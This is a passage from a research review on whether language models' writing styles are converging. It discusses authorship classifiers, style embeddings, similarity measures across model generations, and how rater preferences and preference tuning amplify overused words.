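Shuffling the words breaks up every sentence but keeps word frequencies the same. For the chat models, it lowered accuracy by only about six points beyond the loss from removing punctuation, so word choice alone identifies most answers. Claude used "the", "and" and "of" much less often than the other four models, and it often used "according to" and "based on". GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Accuracy was about 50% even when the classifier saw only the first token of an answer.

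Instructions about length and format had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues asked the four tuned models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. When they asked for plain text without lists or bold type, it fell to 91.4%.

The results for paraphrase and translation don't justify their conclusion that the meaning of an answer identifies the model that wrote it more than the exact wording does. A paraphrase usually keeps the length of a text, the order of its points and much of its layout, all of which differ between models. Modarres and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone reduced accuracy on newer models from 81.4% to 71.9%. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when they also cut off the beginning and end of each answer and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Much of what identifies a model after paraphrasing is therefore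 still form. The remaining accuracy, like the 58.1% for summaries, suggests that models also differ in what they say.

### Why tuned models were easier to tell apart

Much of the nine-point gap between tuned and base models comes from one pair, Llama and Qwen, so the gap is weaker evidence than it first appears that tuning makes models more distinct. Classifiers separated the base versions of Llama and Qwen 81.7% of the time and the tuned versions 97.8% of the time. For each of the other five pairs, accuracy with base models was at least 95.7% and no more than 1.6 points below accuracy with tuned models.

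The two groups also had different tasks. The tuned models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic conversations, while the base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. A tuned model can open a recipe and a history lesson with the same phrase, but a base model's style varies with the passage it continues.

The sampling settings differed too. The tuned models always chose the most probable next token, while the base models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with a repetition penalty that may have suppressed some of their habits. These differences make the base models' texts more varied and so lower the classifier's accuracy.

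Tuning can also make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) samples 50 answers per prompt from successive versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at a temperature of 1, and most of the increase in similarity occurs by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Tuning also adds habits that base models lack. A classifier using only Markdown formatting reached 77.7% accuracy with tuned models, but only 38.5% with base models, which mostly write plain text.

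Tuning can make models' writing recognisably different. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one base model on different models' answers, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart almost perfectly. To measure how much difference tuning usually adds, researchers would need to have base and tuned models write from the same prompts with the same settings.

### Replications on newer models

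Modarres and colleagues repeated the test with eight models from different families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 799 prompts at a temperature of 1. The researchers kept all answers to a prompt in the same set and trained logistic regression on four kinds of feature. With eight models, random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

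| Features | Original answers | Without openings, endings, formatting and punctuation | Paraphrased | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout and punctuation | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and character n-grams | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embeddings | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

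Words and character n-grams again contributed most to telling the models apart. The overall figure of 81.4% is lower than the 97.1% for the chat models of 2024, but this is not evidence that models have converged, because the newer test had eight candidates instead of five, far fewer training answers and a simpler classifier. Sun and colleagues reached 85.5% with their five chat models when they used logistic regression on single words and pairs of words.

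Dietrich's June 2026 study tested whether writing style reveals which model wrote an analysis of a political statement. Some systems have several models assess the same statement and compare their conclusions. Developers hide the models' names because a model might treat another's analysis differently if it recognised the author. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed political statements under identical instructions, and texts by a Qwen and a Llama model formed a fifth class, "unknown".

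T5-base, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, reached an average F1 of 0.991 on statements that were not in its training data. It scored 0.978 on 24 more statements written for a final test. Claude's texts were the easiest to recognise, with an F1 of 1.000, and Gemini's were the hardest, at 0.945.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The temperature was 0.3, so each model repeated itself more than it would at the usual settings, and the classifier saw hundreds of examples of the same task. Stock phrases also helped, such as GPT-5.2's frequent "not verifiable as stated", which could identify it even if the rest of its prose were ordinary. The "unknown" class is a weak test of how the classifier would treat a new model, because the training data included examples of that class.

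Accuracy drops when the prompt supplies the content. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining several sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a text | 35.9% |

The classifier did well on three of the unfamiliar collection's tasks, so the collection can't be the main reason for the low figures. A rewritten text keeps many of the original author's words and nearly all of the ideas, so less of it comes from the model. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports the same pattern for abstracts of academic papers that different models had polished. A classifier separated pairs of models with 80 to 90% accuracy, but only about 60% with four candidates. For the political analyses,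 each model had a set role but no sentences to rewrite, which helps explain why the analyses remained so easy to attribute.

Recognising a developer is also easier than recognising a model. Desai and colleagues collected texts from 34 models. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer. Fable 5.2 could use only what it had learned before the latest models were released, whereas a trained classifier has examples from every candidate. Its errors in naming the exact model may therefore be due more to a lack of examples than to the models writing alike.

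### Authorship embeddings

A classifier learns whatever separates the models in its training data, so each new set of models needs a new classifier, and the accuracies of different classifiers are hard to compare. Authorship embeddings avoid this by using one fixed measure of style for all texts. Researchers train a neural network on texts by thousands of people to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get more similar lists than texts by different people. The researchers don't specify which features matter.

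Several versions are designed to keep the network from recognising authors by their favourite subjects. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) describes one called CISR, which is trained on pairs of texts by one author on different topics. Another, StyleDistance, is trained on artificial examples that separate style from content. LUAR, one of the best known, was trained on ordinary Reddit comments, so it probably responds to topic as well as style.

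Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 ways of representing text on 96 style datasets. The best version of LUAR, a style embedding, scored 50.8 out of 100. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is among the best at comparing meaning, scored 34.7, slightly less than simple counts of function words (36.5). This fits the earlier finding that the embeddings in the Hivemind dispute barely detected authorship. No style embedding was best at everything, since LUAR did well at finding texts by the same author but StyleDistance was better at ignoring content.

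*PersonalBench* (2026) uses LUAR to test how well a model can imitate people. Qwen 3 32B wrote texts in the manner of 50 bloggers, using four methods. Pooling five posts at a time gave these average similarities:

| Texts compared | Similarity in LUAR |
|---|---|
| Two sets of posts by one blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
| A blogger's posts and Qwen's imitations | 0.484 to 0.508 |

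Qwen's imitations of a blogger resembled that blogger's posts less than another blogger's posts did. LUAR could therefore measure the shared shift directly, but this experiment includes only one model, and people may blog about different topics from those in the prompts.

Pooling matters for LUAR, as it does for Delta. With single posts, LUAR ranked a pair by the same blogger above a pair by different bloggers 76% of the time, and pooling five posts raised this to 96%. LUAR was trained only to distinguish people, so it may not detect habits that mainly distinguish chat models, such as their use of markdown.

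### How models can share a style and remain recognisable

Suppose two models' averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 400 independent features, where the standard deviation measures how much one model's texts vary. On any single feature, the two bell curves almost coincide, so the best classifier using that feature alone is right Φ(0.1), or 54%, of the time.

Differences on independent features add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If each of *n* features differs by δ standard deviations, the total distance is δ√*n* and the best accuracy is:

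Accuracy = Φ(δ√*n* / 2)

| Features used | Total distance in standard deviations | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54.0% |
| 25 | 1 | 69.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 400 | 4 | 97.7% |

Now suppose that human writing averages 0 on every feature, model A averages 1.1, and model B averages 0.9. The models are 4 units apart, while model A is 22 units from the human average and model B is 18. A classifier can identify the right model 97.7% of the time, even though both models differ from human writing in the same direction and by about five times as much as they differ from each other.

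*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports shifts of this size in texts by eight real models. Their average lexical diversity is two standard deviations above the human average, and their average entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different words, is one standard deviation above. Logistic regression on only 14 features separated these texts from human ones with more than 90% accuracy in nearly every comparison.

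Features in real texts are not independent, so the number of features in a study doesn't determine how much evidence they provide. If every pair of the 400 features had a correlation of 0.05, and model A scored higher on all of them, the best possible accuracy would fall from 97.7% to about 67%, because the features would mostly repeat the same information. If A instead scored higher on half of the features and lower on the other half, the same correlation would slightly raise accuracy.

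Accuracy is also a poor measure of convergence once it is close to 100%. If the distance between two models halved from 8 standard deviations to 4, the best possible accuracy would only fall from 99.997% to 97.7%. A better classifier or longer texts could easily hide a change that small.

### Distances to report with accuracy

Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell the chat models apart almost perfectly, even though different models' answers to the same prompt had about half of their words in common. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1, answers to the same prompt scored 0.499 if they came from different models and 0.660 if they came from the same model.

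Burrows's Delta is a good measure of style because it has a natural baseline, the distance between two sets of texts by the same model. Desai and colleagues calculated Delta from 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They split each model's texts into two random halves and found a distance of about 0.2 between the halves, so a distance close to 0.2 between two models is hard to distinguish from chance variation. This baseline is probably a little too high, because the halves contain fewer texts than the full samples and answer different prompts. Delta scales each feature by its standard deviation, which here comes from texts by models, so the values can't be compared with distances between human writers.

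The within-model figure should be reported for each model as well as averaged over all models. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) plots many samples from each model and draws an ellipse around 95% of them. Some models have small, isolated ellipses, while others have long ones that overlap with their neighbours.

Two models can look similar on one measure and different on another. Qiu and colleagues score similarity relative to randomly paired answers, so that a high score means two models' answers are nearly as close as repeated answers by one model. The score was 0.905 for embeddings and 0.341 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Very short answers can also reveal large differences that have nothing to do with style. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of one-token answers to prompts such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max always chose 42,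 while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The median divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.075 for the same model and 0.489 between different models.

The accuracy of a classifier trained only on models' answers doesn't depend on how people write. To support a claim that models share a style, a study also needs to measure how much their answers differ from matched human texts and how much those human texts differ from one another.

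## Separating content from wording, and tracking change since 2023

A classifier may tell models apart almost perfectly in both 2024 and 2026, so high accuracy doesn't show whether their writing is becoming more alike. Two studies from 2026 measured the change directly and seem to disagree. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues report that answers from different companies' models have grown closer since 2023. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models have become more like themselves but not more like one another.

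### Measuring content and form separately

Two answers from Qiu and colleagues' data explain what a linear graph is, in the mathematical sense of points joined by lines. One is long, with headings, formulas and a section on applications, and correctly gives each end point a single neighbour. The other is short and plain, and wrongly gives every point two neighbours, which would make the graph a closed loop. The two answers have an embedding similarity of 0.852. Three people rated the pair on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it an average of 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

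To capture such differences, Qiu and colleagues calculate 25 measures in five groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Content | Embeddings of whole answers, matching of sentences, shared word sequences |
| Vocabulary | Variety of words, how common the words are |
| Grammar | Parts of speech, grammatical relations, function words |
| Structure | Length, paragraphs, headings, lists |
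| Style and presentation | Readability, concreteness, emotion, punctuation, bold and italic type, stock openings and closings |

Sentence matching is stricter than comparing whole answers. A program scores each sentence in one answer by its similarity to the closest sentence in the other, then averages the scores. It repeats this in the opposite direction and combines the two averages, *P* and *R*, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Two answers on the same subject score lower if each makes points that the other lacks.

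Parikh isolates content by asking for a single word and counting exact matches, so phrasing and layout can't affect the result. In 28 of 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers from 105 models. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. When Parikh asked just for a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models therefore agree strongly on some content even when measured without embeddings.

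Parikh chose this design partly because of a misleading pilot result. An embedding measure applied to free answers ranked Baidu's ernie-4.5 as the model with the most unusual content, but its answers stood out because of their length and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave more conventional answers than most models.

### How people judge similarity

Qiu and colleagues tested their measures against eight people's ratings of 90 pairs of answers. Three people rated each pair, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a measure puts the pairs in the same order as the raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

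| Measure | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Whether both answers use lists | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Length | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Whether both answers use headings | 0.108 | 0.389 |
| StyleDistance | 0.415 | 0.509 |

With 90 pairs, a correlation of 0.140 is too small to distinguish from zero, so general-purpose embeddings barely track what people notice about form. StyleDistance, the embedding trained to recognise style, does much better.

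Unreliable ratings don't explain the low figure. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.606 for form and only 0.329 for meaning. Noise in the meaning ratings probably lowers every correlation in that column, including the one for embeddings.

A more serious concern is that the researchers edited answers in some pairs to vary their form while keeping their content, which could weaken the link between embeddings and form. But across all 500 pairs in the original collection, embedding similarity also had a correlation of only 0.139 with the use of lists, 0.075 with length and −0.020 with the use of headings. The weak link therefore doesn't depend on the edited pairs.

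Among pairs of answers rated equally similar in meaning, those with more similar form also tended to get higher overall similarity ratings (a partial correlation of 0.326). Meaning mattered more, with a partial correlation of 0.714.

### Normalised similarity

The 25 measures use different units, such as characters, percentages and cosine distances. To rank them on one scale, Qiu and colleagues calculate a normalised similarity from three average distances:

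*N* = (*D*(random) − *D*(between)) / (*D*(random) − *D*(within))

*D*(within) and *D*(between) are the within-model and between-model distances, and *D*(random) is the distance between answers drawn at random from all models and requests. *N* is 1 if different models' answers are as close as one model's repeated answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

For embeddings, the three distances are 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101 in the order of the formula:

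*N* = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.91

The published value, calculated before rounding, is 0.905. For stock openings, the same calculation gives a very different result:

*N* = (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 / 0.289 ≈ 0.11

The published value is 0.115. This measure records only whether an answer begins with a pleasantry such as "Sure!" or "Great question!", so two models that always begin with different pleasantries would count as identical. The distance of 0.324 means that in 32.4% of comparisons, one model's answer begins with a pleasantry and the other's does not.

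| Measure | Within models | Between models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| BLEU distance | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
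| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues summarise the pattern as models saying similar things in different words. But a model's own repeated answers also differ greatly in wording. Their average BLEU similarity is 0.163, compared with 0.061 for answers from different models. Models differ most clearly in how they present their answers. Two answers from the same model differ in whether they use headings in 8% of comparisons, compared with 40% for answers from different models.

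*N* partly measures how much a feature depends on the request. Suppose a habit, such as opening with a pleasantry, is equally likely whatever the user asks. Random pairs from different models are then exactly as far apart as pairs that answer the same request. With 18 models, a few random pairs also come from the same model, so *N* is −1/17, or about −0.06, whether the models' habits differ slightly or greatly.

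Embeddings are at the opposite extreme, because any two answers to the same request look close compared with random pairs. This is a milder form of the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified in the Hivemind baseline. As a check, the raw distances show that different models' answers are still 1.7 times as far apart as one model's repeated answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend using *N* only as a relative ranking, and they use raw distances to study change.

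Fifteen of the 18 models come from five families, with releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026, so some of the differences between models are differences between generations.

### Falling distances between companies since 2023

Patel and colleagues collected answers from 68 models by 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 10 questions from the Alternative Uses Task and 100 open-ended requests from the Hivemind study. The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers divided chronologically into nine groups of three.

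Within each group, they compared only models from different companies, using the same cosine distance between embeddings as Wenger and Kenett. They averaged the distances over all requests for each pair of models, then fitted a straight line to these averages to estimate the change from one group of releases to the next.

| Task | Earliest group | Latest group | Average change per group |
|---|---|---|---|
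| Alternative uses | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

The distance fell by more than 20% on alternative uses, but by only about 5% on the open-ended requests. These requests are closer to what people usually ask chat models, so the smaller decline is a better guide to everyday answers.

To check whether companies with many models were responsible for the trend, the researchers fitted the line 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per company in each group. All 1,000 lines sloped downwards for both tasks, so the direction doesn't depend on which model represents a company. This check doesn't cover every source of uncertainty, because each repetition used the same companies, requests and answers.

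The earliest groups contain few models, and the most influential data points are mostly in those groups. This matters less for the open-ended requests, where the decline is most visible from 2025 onwards. The groups also cover unequal lengths of time because companies released models more often in later years. The slopes therefore give the change per group of releases, and dividing them by a fixed number of months would be misleading.

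### Five model families from 2024 to 2026

Qiu and colleagues measured change in 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They chose one release per year from each of five families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Zhipu's GLM and IBM's Granite. Before sending the requests, they removed instructions about style and format, such as a demand for bullet points, because these would themselves have made the answers alike.

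Within-model distance changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. Newer models therefore repeat themselves more, in form as well as content. Between-model distance changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them.

| Measure | Change in between-model distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Embedding distance | −10.0% |
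| BLEU distance | +1.2% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| How common the words are | +32.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock openings | +85.1% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

On some measures, each model's own answers became more alike between 2024 and 2026, while different models' answers moved further apart. For example, the score for how common a model's words are varied less between its own answers in 2026 (0.080) than in 2024 (0.097), but the average difference between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. On this score, different models' answers were 1.4 times as far apart as one model's repeated answers in 2024, and 2.3 times as far apart in 2026.

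The counts are stronger evidence of growing repetition than of growing difference between models. If the measures were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, 17 or more falls out of 22 would occur less than 1% of the time, and 14 or more rises out of 21 about 9% of the time. Several measures overlap, such as the use of lists and the number of list items per 100 words, so both results are less surprising than these percentages imply.

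The small number of model families is another limitation, because one unusual model affects four of the ten pairs in each year. If none of the five models ended its answers with an offer of further help, and then one started doing so every time, the average distance for stock closings would rise from 0 to 0.4 even though the other four hadn't changed. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling requests, which shows that the changes hold across similar requests but not that they would recur in other model families.

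Some of the divergence in content could come from differences in length. As models' answers became more unequal in length, the longer ones probably gained sentences with no counterpart in the shorter ones. That would increase the sentence-matching and BLEU distances even if the models still agreed on the main points. The vocabulary measure is less vulnerable because it was designed for texts of different lengths.

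The falling distance for lists shows that models are converging in a way readers notice, since list use had the highest correlation with the human ratings of form. A smaller distance means that models more often match in whether they use a list, which could happen through using more lists or fewer.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies agree on the one measure they share, because embedding distance between models fell in both.

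| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 68 open and closed models from 12 companies | 15 open-weight models from five families |
| Period | March 2023 to July 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Answers per request | 1 | At least 30 |
| Measures | Embedding distance | 25 measures, including embedding distance |
| Change in embedding distance | Down by over 20% on alternative uses and about 5% on open-ended requests | Down by 10% on open-ended requests |

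The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because Qiu and colleagues also measured specific points, wording and presentation. The studies also used different models. Most of the 15 open-weight models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so their writing patterns may not match those of the largest commercial systems. Neither study kept model size and architecture fixed over time, so the trends don't show what caused the changes.

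A fall in embedding distance can also mean two different things. If every embedding has length 1, the average distance between answers by models A and B splits exactly:

*D*(A, B) = ½(*W*(A) + *W*(B)) + ½|*a* − *b*|²

*W* is the average distance between two answers by the same model, and *a* and *b* are the two models' average embeddings. The last term measures how far apart the models' typical answers are. With Qiu and colleagues' averages for all 18 models, the within-model part is 0.101 and the gap between typical answers is 0.075, so more than half of the between-model distance is variation that would also appear between two answers by one model.

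The following invented figures show how the distance can fall while the models' typical answers move apart.

| | Variation within models | Gap between typical answers | Between-model distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Newer models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Patel and colleagues collected one answer per request, so they can't separate these parts. Their trend could mean that the companies' typical answers have become more similar, that each model repeats itself more, or both. A person who puts one question to several models would see less variety in any of these cases, but the models would have converged only if the companies' typical answers had become more similar.

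Parikh's one-word answers provide another test of whether content is converging. Parikh calculates each answer's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that other models give the same word, with a small correction for words that no other model used. Each additional bit means the answer is half as common. The answer "oak" scores less than a tenth of a bit, while a tree that no other model names scores nearly ten bits.

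Across six major companies' models, average surprisal fell slightly in later releases (rank correlation −0.27), but the trend disappeared when Parikh accounted for whether each release was a larger or smaller model in its series. Individual companies' scores still changed, falling from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's score then rose to 1.98 with Sonnet 5.5.

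These scores compare each model with the whole pool of 105, which contains far more recent models than old ones. An older model may look unusual because the pool includes few others from its time. The results therefore provide little evidence that content has steadily converged across the industry, although several companies' models have moved towards the most common answers.

### Lower diversity within newer models

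*More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, by Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, examines variety in grammar. The researchers gave each model a New York Times headline and the first three words of the article, and the model wrote the opening paragraph. They compared an older group of base models from 2023, including early Llama models, with a newer group made up of GPT-4o and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The human baseline was the newspaper's own paragraphs from 2023 and 2025.

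A hand-built computer grammar of English analysed each sentence into constructions, such as a noun with an adjective before it. It also sorted words into detailed classes according to what they can combine with. If construction or word class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the total, the two measures of diversity are:

- Shannon index: −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ
- Simpson diversity: 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

Both are higher when a writer uses many types at similar rates. The Shannon index responds more to rare types.

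The diversity of the newspaper's writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and its constructions were more varied than any model's. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions, word classes and punctuation than the older ones. The older models used a wider range of word classes than the journalists.

| Writers | Average sentence length (tokens) | Share of sentences with 15 tokens or fewer |
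|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 22 | 32 to 33% |
| Older base models | 18 to 19 | 35 to 39% |
| Newer tuned models | 26 to 30 | 1 to 4% |

The newer models wrote long but regular sentences, and the computer grammar could analyse more of them. Like the models in other grammatical studies, they often used participial phrases, such as "killing all on board". They used fewer names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o also used few quotations, which are common in news reports.

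All the newer models in the table moved away from the newspaper towards longer sentences, but their release date may not be the cause. Unlike the older models, they were tuned, and they also received different instructions. They had to write as professional journalists and produce a single paragraph of several sentences, which could itself discourage short sentences and fragments.

Lower diversity within each model doesn't imply that models have converged. Suppose two older models each use four sentence patterns equally often, and their successors each use only two. Each successor is less diverse than its predecessor, but the two successors may use different patterns from each other.

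| Models | Patterns used by A | Patterns used by B | Simpson diversity of each | Overlap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | Complete |
| Newer pair, same habits | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.50 | Complete |
| Newer pair, different habits | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0.50 | None |

Diversity falls by the same amount in both newer pairs, but the models in one pair remain identical, while those in the other no longer share any patterns. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the models' distributions with each other, which the diversity scores don't do.

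### Habits that change with each generation

Models from different companies can also change together without becoming more alike. For *Beyond "AI Language"*, Karolina Rudnicka and Thomas Juzek gave six models the same prompts that other researchers had given to six models in 2024. They used principal component analysis to compare the frequencies of 150 common words in the texts about health misinformation. The first component, which accounted for 37.6% of the variation, largely separated the 2024 models' texts from the newer models' texts.

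The older texts used words such as "individuals", "information" and "promoting" more often, while the newer ones favoured "because", "not", "but" and "real". All six older models were on one side of the divide, and five of the six models in the newer group were on the other. The exception was Mistral's Nemo, which dates from mid-2024 but was included in the newer group. The researchers also reran an older Mistral model, and its new texts were similar to its original ones. The shift is therefore more likely to come from the models than from differences in how the researchers collected the texts.

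Contracted negatives such as "don't" became much more frequent in the newer group, even when Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses them most, is excluded. But the newer models still differ widely in their total use of contractions, including forms such as "it's", from 1,236 per million words for GPT-5.4 Mini to 30,612 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the older group, the range was 120 to 5,502. Most of the increase in spread comes from Claude, so it doesn't show that all the models moved apart.

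Models' favourite words change, so a fixed list is a poor way to track them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) follows 17 words associated with AI in papers from a human-computer interaction conference. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as frequent as in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 had fallen below their original level. The rise and fall was especially clear for "delve". Researchers may have learned to delete such words, and newer models may use them less.

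*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers some evidence that the models themselves changed. The Korean words for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore", which are among the words that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, produces most often, peaked in abstracts in 2024 and 2025 and then became less common. The words still becoming more common in 2026 are ones that 2026 models from several companies tend to use.

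A researcher who kept using the 2024 list could mistake this turnover for a return to human style, or for the end of a habit that models shared. Deriving a new list for each generation of models, using the same procedure and matched human texts, would avoid that error.

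## How raters and preference tuning shape a common style

Raters could be one cause of shared shifts such as the change in models' common words between 2024 and 2026. For this to happen, raters must prefer answers with a particular writing habit, tuning on their preferences must make models use it often, and different developers' raters must have similar tastes. Researchers have good evidence that tuning amplifies preferences and some evidence about what raters prefer, but they know much less about whether raters' tastes are similar across developers.

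### Do raters prefer the overused words?

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) examines 21 words, including "delves" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overuses and that spread rapidly through biomedical abstracts after 2020. The words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older research abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so pretraining text alone seemed unlikely to explain the overuse.

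To test whether raters were responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none. They then asked 201 people in India which abstract they preferred. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall, though participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The method may have hidden a preference, because ChatGPT had to include words such as "surpasses" even when they didn't fit the paper's content.

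In a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and had both versions continue the text.

| Word | Base model, per million words | Tuned model, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| "underscore" (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
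| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| "radar" | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the base model's 2.3 million words, so the size of the increase for "nuanced" is very uncertain. "Radar" is on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar. But the general pattern is clear, because the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than the abstracts' human authors did.

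For the rating experiment, the tuned Llama used lists of keywords to write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward removed every version with "delve" or another notorious word, then scored the rest by how many tuning-favoured words they contained. They kept the 30 pairs that differed most in score and were roughly equal in length.

The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

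By a simple test, chance would produce a preference as large as 52.4% less than 1% of the time. That test treats every rating as independent, although each pair received about 135 ratings and some pairs may have had one better abstract. A second analysis allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0%, when it should test for a difference from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The preference is therefore credible for these 30 pairs but less certain for other abstracts.

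Participants' reactions also depended on the word. When the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced", they chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested in a new study. If raters turn against words that have become notorious, preference tuning could help explain why the words models overuse change from one generation to the next.

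### From a slight preference to a habit

Even a preference of 52.4% can have a large effect after tuning. In the standard method, training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine the known solution to this problem. If π₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer and *r* is the answer's reward, the ideal tuned model gives it a probability proportional to:

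π₀ × exp(*r*/β)

For two kinds of answer with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, this means:

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β)

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one answer to another depends on the gap between the two answers' rewards. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer. If they prefer it 52.4% of the time, the gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

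Suppose model A uses a certain wording in 20% of its answers and model B uses it in 40%. Both developers' raters prefer the wording 52.4% of the time, and nothing else about the answers affects the reward.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Model A after tuning | Model B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 63% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 97% | 99% |

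The same raters can push two models in the same direction without making them more alike. Both models use the wording more in every row, but their odds of using it differ by the same factor, 2.67, before and after tuning. At a β of 0.1, the gap between their rates of use grows from 20 to 24 percentage points, and it closes only when both rates approach 100%.

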